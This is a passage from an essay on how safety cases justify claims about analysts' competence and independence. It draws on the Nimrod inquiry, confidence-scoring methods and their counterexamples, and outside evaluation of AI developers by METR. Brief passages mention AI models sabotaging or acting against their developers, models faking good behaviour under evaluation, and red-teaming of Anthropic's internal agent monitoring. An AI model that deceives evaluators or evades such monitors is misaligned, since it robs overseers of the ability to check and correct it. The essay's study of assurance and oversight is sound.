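BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The table lists the inquiry's findings, taken mostly from the summary that Parallel Project Training reprints.

| Organisation | Findings about competence | Facts that bear on independence |
|---|---|---|
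| BAE Systems | Rushed and badly managed work, with errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation | Successor to the companies that introduced the design flaws; hid from its customer how many hazards it had left unfinished |
| Ministry project team | Gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision; did not check BAE Systems' work | Did not properly appoint an independent adviser to audit the safety case; worked amid heavy pressure to cut costs |
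| QinetiQ | Sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting; asked no intelligent questions there | Never clarified its role; signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |

BAE Systems was in effect analysing its own aircraft. Its predecessor Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. Another predecessor, British Aerospace, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. All three changes played a crucial part in the loss. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that one of the ministry's mistakes was to assume it could relax once the original manufacturers had the job. The summary describes poor work, followed by concealment of how much remained to be done, but does not blame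 the failure on a wish to protect old design decisions.

BAE Systems had recorded the fatal fire hazard, the danger from the duct, as Hazard H73 but had not assessed it properly. Many other entries were in the same state, with 40% of the hazards left "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which the inquiry thought should have been a "wake up call".

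A reviewer might have been able to raise the alarm about H73 just by reading the reports and asking why so many hazards were still open, which takes no rare knowledge or originality. QinetiQ was a separate organisation from BAE Systems, so on organisational distance alone it would have met the highest IEC grade of independence. But a reviewer who doesn't read the work catches none of the author's mistakes, so the pair's miss rate is the same as the author's. The ministry's team and QinetiQ also relied on the same assurances from BAE Systems, so the three apparent layers of scrutiny depended largely on one source.

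QinetiQ's safeguards may not have covered the commercial pressure it faced in its work on the Nimrod. The ministry had created the company in 2001 out of its own research agency, and the National Audit Office (2007) describes a Compliance Regime set up to protect the independence of QinetiQ's advice once it was a commercial supplier. The concern was that a company might advise the ministry on equipment while hoping to sell it equipment. That concern grew after April 2008, when restrictions on QinetiQ's manufacturing contracts ended, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* urged the ministry to manage the regime actively. Slides from the IET (2012), which cite the inquiry's findings on the Nimrod, mention tension between QinetiQ and the ministry's team, and a company anxious to stay on good terms and not lose business. An adviser can face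 that pressure even if it sells only advice.

The ministry's team had its own divided loyalties, because it was responsible for the safety of an aircraft that the RAF needed to fly and was part of an organisation trying to cut its output costs by 20%. Haddon-Cave found that financial pressure had weakened the ministry's airworthiness regime and distracted people from safety. Even if nobody told the team to overlook a fire hazard, that pressure could affect who got the job, how much time they had and whether anyone senior read the result.

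Competence and independence are hard to separate in these findings. A more competent representative at the handover meeting might have asked about the open hazards despite the commercial pressure, and a representative with no business to lose might have refused to sign despite a poor briefing. The inquiry found fault with both competence and independence, and an improvement in either could have changed the outcome. This counts against a safety case that uses strong evidence of one to compensate for weak evidence of the other.

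Both organisations changed their arrangements afterwards. A ministry working group, set up in response to the loss, examined the role and level of independence of safety auditors, according to guidance from DE&S (2011), the ministry's equipment and support arm. GovCon Wire (2010) reported that QinetiQ commissioned a review by Sir Robert Nelson and created the post of Group Safety Director. A director inside the company can make sure that staff read the reports and come to meetings prepared, but can't remove the company's interest in keeping its clients.

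### Distance and access to information

A more distant analyst usually knows less about the system, so more distance is not always better. The people who built M know which training runs behaved strangely and which safeguards they added in a hurry, and an outsider may not know enough to ask. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, lists an imbalance of skills between developers and assessors among the known weaknesses of safety-case practice.

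The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much less an outside reviewer can know and still be as useful as an inside one. If an author and an inside reviewer each miss 20% of the hazards, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 12%. An outsider whose errors are unrelated to the author's could miss as many as 60% of the hazards and the pair would do equally well, because 0.2 × 0.6 is also 12%. If that outsider missed only 40%, the joint figure would fall to 8%. In practice the outsider's errors will be partly related to the author's, if only because some hazards are hard for everyone to spot, so the margin is smaller.

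The comparison also assumes that reviewers report whatever they find. The inside reviewer finds 40% of the hazards that the author missed. If this reviewer reports only three-quarters of them for fear of delaying the release, 30% of the missed hazards are added to the list, and the share still missing rises from 12% to 14%. Financial and managerial ties mostly affect what reviewers report, while shared training mostly affects what they find. A reviewer with a different employer may therefore report more of what they find but still overlook the same hazards.

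Haddon-Cave recommended that people who know the equipment write the safety case, and applied his principle of independence to setting safety policy, regulation, auditing and enforcement. He wanted safety cases to be "home-grown", and complained that outsourced ones lacked vital input from operators. He also warned organisations that buy in expertise not to "outsource your thinking", and to remain able to judge what they have bought.

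Distinguishing the ways in which an analyst can be independent eases the conflict further. An analyst can see M's test results and still be independent of the manager who sets its release date. The developer could open its records and make its engineers available, while a different body chose the analysts, paid them and received their report. How much of this access AI developers give external evaluators is a separate question. Even with this arrangement, analysts who spend months with the engineers may come to see M as the engineers do. Writing their own list before they read the developer's partly protects against this, provided they then read the developer's list with care.

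Formal distance is also an imperfect guide to how someone will behave. The Defence Secretary requested the Nimrod inquiry, which worked on ministry premises with some staff seconded from the ministry, as the London Review of Books notes. It still named senior people in the ministry and both companies and criticised them severely. QinetiQ was formally more independent, as an outsider to the Nimrod's design, but it signed off the safety case. The ISA Working Group treats recognising a threat to one's independence, and acting on it, as a skill that assessors need. To show that M's analysts have this skill, a developer could produce an unwelcome finding from their earlier work, with a record of who tried to soften it and what the final report contained.

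## Why critics say these claims are asserted rather than shown

Critics of personnel claims object that readers treat a document as evidence of more than it records. QinetiQ, for example, signed the Nimrod safety case as independent adviser without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Its signature accurately recorded its approval but was poor evidence that it had examined the work.

A developer asserts a claim by stating it and records it by keeping related documents. To demonstrate the claim, the developer needs a result that would probably have been different if the claim were false.

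| Claim about M's analysts | Assertion | Record | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can find ways M could help an intruder | "The analysts were competent" | CVs, certificates, a training log | They found most of the hazards that someone had planted in a test system |
| They were free of pressure from the manager who sets M's release date | "The analysts were independent" | An organisation chart | They reported a hazard that delayed an earlier release, and it stayed in the final report |
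| A specialist reviewed their list | "An expert reviewed the list" | A signature and a date | The reviewer's comments, and the changes that followed |

Records have some value, since forging a CV is riskier than writing "competent" in a safety case. But every document in the "Record" column could be genuine even if the claim beside it were false.

### Four questions about a hazard log

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) is the most detailed attempt to break a personnel claim into parts that an assessor can check. One of the group, Tim Kelly, had co-written the 2011 proposal for separate confidence arguments. In earlier interviews, the group had found that experienced safety experts often formed an overall opinion of the evidence first. When questioned further, the experts gave reasons that they normally left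 unstated, including the techniques and the people behind the evidence. Nair and colleagues collected such reasons into a template for a confidence argument and added to it after studying 16 assessment checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. They also wrote a software tool for filling in the template.

Their running example is the completeness claim itself. The goal is that all hazards of System X have been identified and recorded, and the evidence is a hazard log. As in the 2011 proposal, the assessor considers whether the log is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate. Trustworthiness covers the people, the process, the tools, the log's contents and its past use. The personnel branch has four standard goals:

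- The people have past knowledge of producing or checking such a log in a similar context.
- They are competent to produce it.
- They are independent from each other.
- They have the required experience of the domain.

The competence goal is tied to a task, which makes it better than the developer's sentence about M. The independence goal is narrow, since it requires only that someone other than its author verified the log.

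To show how the method works, Nair and colleagues use only competence and independence, with two questions for each. They took the questions from a Railway Safety Commission checklist that assessors use.

| Question, in short | Example answer | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone other than the log's developer verify it? | Yes, 80% certain | Whether the verifier read it closely or has the same blind spots |
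| Do the documents identify the team's manager, so that someone can confirm independence? | Absolutely, 100% certain | Whether the manager has an interest in the result |
| Are there records of who took part in the hazard workshops, with organisation and role? | Maybe, 50% certain | Whether they contributed anything |
| Is there information on the competency of the personnel? | Yes, 80% certain | What the information says |

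Only the question about the verifier concerns how people worked. The others are about whether the project has certain records. An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to all four without having any opinion on whether the analysts can find hazards. The last two questions are meant to support the goal that the analysts are competent, but a positive answer to them shows only that the records exist.

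The tool does let users write their own questions and attach documents such as a CV, and the example is mainly meant to show the arithmetic. But the questions come from a real checklist, so the problem isn't limited to one paper.

### How the answers become a rating

The arithmetic comes from Evidential Reasoning, a method for combining uncertain judgements. The assessor gives each answer a grade from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("absolutely") and a degree of certainty. "Yes, 80% certain" is recorded as a belief of 0.8 in grade 4, with the other 0.2 left as doubt, unassigned to any grade. This is useful because an assessor who knows nothing about the team can record that.

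Each answer also has a weight, w, which is 0.5 when there are two. Multiplying the belief in a grade by the weight gives its mass, m, and r is whatever remains of 1 after adding up an answer's masses. When the method combines answers A and B, the belief in a grade is proportional to

(m for A × m for B) + (m for A × r for B) + (r for A × m for B).

A grade therefore gains support if both answers favour it, or if one favours it and the other leaves room for it. The doubt is proportional to

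(r for A × r for B) − (1 − w for A) × (1 − w for B).

The last step is to scale the results so that the grades and the doubt add up to 100%.

For independence, "yes" at 80% certainty has a mass of 0.4, leaving 0.6, and "absolutely" at 100% has a mass of 0.5, leaving 0.5. Before scaling, combining them gives "yes" 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, "absolutely" 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and doubt 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing each by the total of 0.55 gives 36.4%, 54.5% and 9.1%. The two answers on competence produce 23.1% "maybe", 46.2% "yes" and 30.8% doubt.

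The same steps then combine independence with competence, and the five grades become levels of confidence in the log. The top row of the next table is the result Nair and colleagues report. The other rows, which are not in their paper, show what the same formulas give if the assessor's answers about competence are worse.

| Answers | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
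| As in the paper | 0% | 0% | 9.9% | 45.2% | 28.1% | 16.8% |
| "Definitely not", with full certainty, on whether competence information exists | 28.8% | 0% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 28.8% | 13.6% |
| The same answer on workshop records as well | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 17.4% | 26.1% | 4.3% |

If the assessor is certain that the project has no information about anyone's competence, 48% of the belief is still at "high" or "very high". If there are no workshop records either, the figure is about 43%. Both figures remain this high because the method lets strength in one factor, here the good answers about independence, offset weakness in another. That may be reasonable when choosing a car, but independence does not make up for an inability to find hazards.

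The result also depends on the weights. In an earlier sketch of the same example, Nair and colleagues gave competence a weight of 0.6 and independence 0.4. With those weights, the 48% in the middle row falls to about 32%. Nair and colleagues call the weights hypothetical and don't explain how an assessor should choose them.

The method's last step reduces the distribution to one word, and the paper does this incorrectly. Nair and colleagues say they use the median, and they report "medium". But they take the median of the five percentages (0, 0, 9.9, 45.2 and 28.1), which is 9.9, the percentage for "medium". The median grade is the one that contains the halfway point when the grades are in order, and that is "high". It would still be "high" if all 16.8% of the doubt belonged at the bottom of the scale, since 16.8% + 9.9% is 26.7%, and adding the 45.2% for "high" takes the total past half.

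The paper uses the same 9.9% to conclude that the assessor has "very low" confidence in the assessment, although the assessor assigned 83.2% of the belief to one grade or another. In the middle row of the table, the median of the five percentages is 19.2%, which belongs to "high", so under the paper's rule the log's rating would rise from "medium" to "high" if the information on competence disappeared.

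The mistake is easy to correct, and the tool also displays the whole distribution as a bar chart. A reader would know something was wrong from seeing 28.8% at each end of the scale, but not from the word alone.

### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed this technique and eleven others for NASA. Most of the proposals relied on a worked example with a plausible answer. One plausible answer is weak evidence that a technique is reliable, so Graydon and Holloway altered the examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and one had an example too unclear to alter fairly.

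For the hazard log, the critics imagined two safety engineers whom everyone knows from long experience to be "hopelessly incompetent". The engineers work independently, a manager has documented that they do, and records confirm that they attended training. An assessor could answer "absolutely" to all four questions, because a history of incompetence is also information on competency. If the assessor is fully certain of each answer, the method gives 100% belief in "very high" trustworthiness.

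Assessors probably wouldn't read the question so literally. One who knew about the engineers would presumably answer "no", on the grounds that the question must be about information that shows competence. But then the assessor's common sense, rather than the method, prevents the error, and it offers little protection when the assessor doesn't know the engineers and finds a tidy personnel file.

Another counterexample directly concerns the completeness of a hazard list. Zhao and colleagues proposed a technique based on Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. In their example, 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. At 99.9%, confidence in safety was 90.0%, and at 0.1% it was still 86.4%. Someone almost sure that the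 list was incomplete would therefore remain quite confident that the system was safe. In a safety case that used this technique, the analysts' competence would hardly affect the calculated confidence in safety.

How analysts divide up the hazards can also affect the result. In a variant of an example by Ayoub and colleagues, there are 21 hazards and the evidence about one of them is strongly unfavourable. The calculated support for the safety claim is 0.765, compared with 0.801 when that evidence is favourable, so the good evidence about the other hazards largely offsets it. If the analysts describe 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, the support falls to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same. A team could therefore improve its score, intentionally or not, by splitting hazards more finely.

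These examples show that the techniques can fail, but not how often they do. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be accurate often enough to be worth using. Showing this would require studies in which typical analysts assess typical arguments, and Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose a technique. They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Agreement between assessors wouldn't be enough, since assessors would always agree if a technique rated every argument "medium".

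Surveys were the closest thing to a test of the hazard-log technique. In the 2014 report, nine practitioners saw a presentation and a video of the tool, then answered questions. Six agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments. A later paper, which Graydon and Holloway examined, reported a survey of 21 safety experts. Four strongly agreed with the same statement, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

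Graydon and Holloway make two objections to this survey. Study participants sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, and the papers describe no precautions against this. The experts also had no data on how accurate the technique was, so nobody knows whether they could judge it. This second objection is much like the one to personnel claims in safety cases. The survey shows that qualified people approved of the technique, but a reader has to assume that they can tell whether such a technique works.

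The template may also take too much work to complete properly. Each item of evidence needs at least 51 GSN elements, and a large safety case may cite thousands of items. The tool draws the diagrams, but someone still has to answer the questions. An assessor with several thousand forms to complete seems likely to answer from the file rather than talk to the analysts.

### Settling soundness before calculating

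In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby respond to Graydon and Holloway by proposing that reviewers first check whether each step of the argument is logically sound and look for reasons to doubt it. Reviewers would calculate confidence only for arguments that pass these checks, mainly to compare them or to decide where more effort would help.

This deals with several of the counterexamples. If the evidence about one of 21 hazards is strongly unfavourable, reviewers should judge the claim about that hazard unsupported and stop the argument there, whatever the average is. For the example by Zhao and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a condition on the whole step, and multiply confidence in the claims about the listed hazards by confidence in the list. If those claims together have 90% confidence and the list has 85%, the result is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%.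 Confidence of 0.1% in the list would give 0.09%, although reviewers should have rejected the argument well before this calculation.

The method also separates what the evidence is from what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first a measured claim and the second a useful claim, and an author has to justify the step from one to the other. For M, the measured claim might be "The file contains CVs and training records for all five analysts", and the useful claim might be "These five analysts can find the ways M could help an outsider break into a company's network". The files record the analysts' competence but don't demonstrate it. Reviewers can use the likelihood ratio to judge the step between the two claims, as in the earlier illustration with credentials.

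Bloomfield and Rushby say their method is not susceptible to any of the counterexamples, but they don't discuss the incompetent engineers. The method would probably catch the problem if the safety case included the claim "The engineers are competent", because a reviewer who knew their history would reject it. If the claim were "Information on competence is available" instead, it would be true, and a reviewer would have to notice that it doesn't support the hazard log. The method makes this easier to notice, but it still relies on reviewers who are competent to judge the step and willing to reject it.

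### Finding whose competence matters most

A safety case may name more people than anyone has time to test, often dozens. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) offers a way to decide whom to check first. The work began when someone discovered, after a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every result obtained with it, in many branches of the argument. An untrained engineer or a careless approver could do the same damage, and an ordinary GSN diagram wouldn't show its extent.

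Hobbs and colleagues label each item of evidence with its author, approver, equipment used, document length, and submission and approval times. A program then searches for suspicious patterns, lowers confidence in everything connected with the same person, and recalculates confidence in the top claim.

One test of the program used an invented but realistic safety case for a train-control system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 items of evidence. The program detected that "Jane Green" had approved a 29-page verification report 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission, and it then marked all her approvals as doubtful. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68% because she had approved almost every verification report.

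Nearly three hours for 29 pages is about six minutes a page, so the alarm could easily be false. The more useful result is that about two-thirds of the confidence depended on one approver, which would be true even if she had read every word. Hobbs and colleagues would respond to such a finding by checking the person's competence. If the check finds problems, another engineer should review that person's work.

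The size of the drop depends on the model as well as the person. Hobbs and colleagues use an example in which the claim that a system's hazards are adequately mitigated needs two things: that the analysts identified all the hazards, and that the engineers mitigated each one. When a claim needs all its supports, and every link has full strength, confidence in the claim is

(1 − k) × x₁ × x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the confidence in each support and k is the doubt that remains even if both are certain. With k at 0.1 and both supports at 90%, the result is about 73%. If doubts about the analysts halve the confidence in the hazard list, the result also halves, to about 36%. In the technique by Zhao and colleagues, a far greater loss of confidence in the list lowered confidence in safety by only about three percentage points. A developer who wants to know how much the analysts' competence matters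 should therefore check first that the model can register it.

This kind of analysis identifies whose competence matters most, but doesn't establish that anyone is competent. It is also easy to game. Hobbs and colleagues imagine an approver who doesn't read a document but waits a couple of days before signing so that the tool raises no alarm. Approval time is only indirect evidence of reading, and anyone who knows how the tool uses it can make it look better without reading any more.

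### Evidence about evidence, and where it stops

In *Safety Assurance*, published four years before his paper on competence criteria, Sandom (2011) argues more broadly that safety claims often depend on professional judgement that nobody has examined. He notes that some dependence is unavoidable because testing to even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 would take more than ten years. He considers judgement poor when people accept subjective evidence as fact without considering its source.

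Putting a number on a judgement can hide the fact that it is a judgement. Sandom warns of circular reasoning, in which a judgement rests on a probability that itself came from judgement. Suppose that M's analysts feel they have found about 95% of the hazards. Somebody enters "95%" in a risk calculation, and the safety case then cites the calculation as a reason to trust the hazard list. The analysts' opinion is being used to support itself, but a reader who sees only the calculation may mistake the 95% for a measurement.

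Sandom's remedy is metaevidence, or evidence about evidence. It should cover, among other things, whether the data are sufficient and representative, whether anyone has looked for evidence against the claim, and whether the people who made the judgements were competent to make them. He also wants a consensus of competent professionals instead of one person's opinion, although people with the same training can all miss the same hazard.

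Metaevidence is evidence too, so a sceptic can ask for evidence about it. A developer cites the analysts' competence to support M's hazard list, and an assessor's report to support the claim that they are competent. The assessor's competence then needs support, perhaps from a certificate, which depends on an examiner's competence. Sandom recognises this regress. His rule is to seek at least one level of metaevidence for all but the simplest systems, and to stop when more would add little value. He leaves that decision to professional judgement or consensus.

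Relying on judgement to end a regress that began with doubts about judgement looks circular, but whether that matters depends on how good the checks are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of analysis teams are incompetent and an assessor detects 80% of those. That leaves 4% of all teams incompetent and undetected. If a check on the assessor raises the detection rate to 85%, it leaves 3%, a gain of only one percentage point, so it is sensible to stop at the assessor. But if the assessor detects only 20% of incompetent teams, 16% of all teams are incompetent and undetected, and a further check that replaced this assessor with one who detects 80% would gain 12 points. Sandom's rule works if the first level of checking is good, but somebody who stops at that level doesn't find out whether it is.

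A test result is therefore a better place to stop than another person's opinion. If M's analysts have searched a test system for planted hazards, checking their list against the answers takes much less skill than finding the hazards did. Planting realistic hazards also requires competence, so the regress doesn't disappear. But the disagreement is now about a test that other people can repeat, and that is much easier to inspect than an examiner's opinion of an analyst.

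### Looking for reasons to doubt the claim

Most of the evidence in a competence file is favourable, because the people who compile it are trying to support a claim. Sandom wants safety engineers to treat a safety claim as a hypothesis and try to prove it false. He cites Kinnersly's review of three major safety standards, of which only the UK's Defence Standard 00-56 required developers to consider counter-evidence.

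Defeaters are a way to write such challenges into the argument. They can challenge a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. "The analysts might not be competent" is too vague to be a defeater because it doesn't identify anything to investigate. The following examples for M are more useful.

| What the defeater attacks | Defeater | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
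| The claim that the analysts were competent for this task | None of them has analysed a model that can run its own code | A good result in a trial on such a model, or an additional analyst who has |
| The evidence that they took part in the workshops | People on the attendance list may have said nothing or left early | Minutes that name who proposed each hazard |
| The inference from their competence to a complete list | They examined a version of M without web access | A new analysis of the current version |
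| The claim that they were independent | The manager who sets the release date also chose the analysts | A second team chosen by somebody else |

Bloomfield and Rushby say an argument isn't ready until its authors have dealt with every defeater by refuting it with evidence, changing the argument so that the defeater no longer applies, or accepting it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. The last option is difficult with a hazard list, because it is hard to show that an unknown hazard poses a negligible risk.

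*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) combines defeaters with a way of assessing confidence without percentages. Every claim is true, false or uncertain. If the justification for a step is true, the conclusion takes the value of the argument below it. Otherwise the conclusion is uncertain, however strong the rest of the argument is.

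Suppose a second search of M found no new hazards, and this is evidence that the list of hazards is complete only if the searchers were competent. If their competence is uncertain, so is the completeness of the list. Under this rule, good answers about independence can't compensate for missing evidence of competence, although they could in the calculation for the hazard log.

Hafver and colleagues let an assessor call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong:

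- The evidence points consistently one way, and someone has actively looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trusted and free of conflicts of interest, or another trusted party without such conflicts has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and the people who used them did so correctly, or qualified, independent experts have approved a new method.

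The last two criteria also contain claims about personnel, so the test meant to settle the matter leads back to Sandom's regress. The test is also strict enough that, in the worked example of a tool for detecting cracks in images, one unresolved doubt about whether experts see more cracks in person than in pictures leaves the top claim uncertain. For a system as new as M, an honest assessor might never be able to call the hazard list complete.

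Hafver and colleagues allow an assessor to treat a weakly supported claim as an assumption if someone has a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect that it no longer holds and respond. M's developer could try to do this by monitoring for unlisted hazards after release and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. That would protect people only from hazards that give some warning before they do serious harm. The method is new, and Hafver and colleagues have not tested it on real cases.

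Defeaters address confirmation bias more directly than they address the treatment of safety cases as a paperwork exercise, both weaknesses that Hawkins identified in 2025. An author who has to write down reasons why the analysts might have failed is at least looking for failures. Defeaters work better when somebody else writes them because, as Sandom points out, people responsible for a safety claim are badly placed to try to refute it. However, the outsider needs to know enough about M to think of good objections, and a list of defeaters can be incomplete, just as a list of hazards can.

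Defeaters can also become a formality. An author can choose weak objections and answer them with more assertions, such as replying to the objection that the analysts had never worked on such a model by saying that they received appropriate training. A reviewer who suspects this can check what the objections changed. If the author closed every defeater on the day it was written, and none led to a newly identified hazard, a new analyst or a narrower claim, they probably tested very little.

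## What AI developers and laws say about who analyses the risks

Some AI developers now publish details about who analysed their models' risks, which gives a reviewer more to examine than the sentence about model M. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the danger that its models might act harmfully on their own. The report rates the risk as very low but not fully negligible, and names four authors and two internal reviewers. Anthropic released it with the internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models.

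Readers can look up what named people have done before, and those people have a reputation to lose. But the names don't show who proposed each risk, how long the work took or which ideas the authors rejected.

The outside reviews are more informative about how people worked. For the 2025 report, METR had an unredacted copy, a draft of the internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR had five passages that the public version leaves out, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Unlike QinetiQ with the Nimrod reports, METR had evidently read the document, because it asked so many questions about specific parts of it.

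METR also published two versions of that review. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second accounts for changes expected in the public text (METR, 2026). An appendix describes the differences, so readers can see how METR's assessment changed along with the report.

METR was working from Anthropic's analysis, though, and the comments of Anthropic's own reviewers. These materials are right for checking an argument but less suitable for finding a missing hazard, because they direct attention to the hazards Anthropic had already considered.

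Dividing up the work has a similar drawback. METR reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on misalignment and on automated research and development, and Anthropic asked SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Each reviewer can find faults in the part it reviews, but the completeness claim is about whether the report includes every chapter it needs, so someone also has to be responsible for checking whether any are missing.

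### Findings that readers can't check

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer would probably not welcome the second finding, so its publication is some evidence that METR was free to disagree.

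On the same day, METR released an estimate of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team did roughly 27 person-weeks of work over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

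METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can see little of what persuaded METR. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it.

Because of the redactions, readers can't judge whether much of the evidence supports the conclusion, as they could with most safety documents. They can ask only who looked at it, so the argument depends more on METR's competence and independence than it otherwise would. METR reduces this problem with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which serves much the same purpose as a list of assurance deficits.

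Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks. This is a serious reason, and it applies to any hazard analysis whose evidence would help a competitor or an attacker. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR relied on Anthropic's data, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

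Other outside assessments have involved fewer important redactions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

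METR is financially independent enough to risk losing any one developer's goodwill. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't do this work without access, and each developer decides whether to grant it.

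Companies that use the same well-regarded reviewer are also more likely to share errors. If METR's staff lack some piece of knowledge, they could overlook the same hazard at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The best public evidence of METR's ability comes from exercises in which its staff found weaknesses in AI companies' systems. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, also over three weeks. These results show that the outsiders could find weaknesses the companies hadn't, but not what share of the total they found.

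### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that this access would let outsiders follow a model's development and examine the decisions behind its behaviour, as well as test it before release.

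Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that evaluators need expertise in assessing what frontier models can do, including how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behaviour. They also need to be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists two further requirements: access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

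This defines competence and independence much better than the phrase "competent, independent people" does, because it specifies a task and the ties that matter. But both definitions have gaps. Someone can be excellent at measuring a capability that others have named without being good at thinking of unnamed ones. The definition of independence covers ties to Anthropic but not shared training.

METR was the first organisation to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have offices, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR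 can publicly object to any redaction.

Anthropic also separates the six from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. According to Clubic, even those colleagues have no access to the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the people best placed to notice a mistake cannot check the work.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs does not accept that six people are enough. He objects that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, so something will go unreviewed. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

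A rough calculation supports some of what each of them says. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluators have time to read a random tenth of Anthropic's incident records. If only one record reveals a hazard that nobody has listed, they have a 10% chance of reading it. If 20 records reveal the same kind of hazard, they have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of reading at least one. A small team can therefore be good at detecting a widespread problem and still be likely to miss an isolated one. Good evaluators would not choose records at random, but they need some idea of where to look in order to choose better.

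Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike the banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. CNA notes that experts consider this a threat to independence. Reuters also reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had since become more open.

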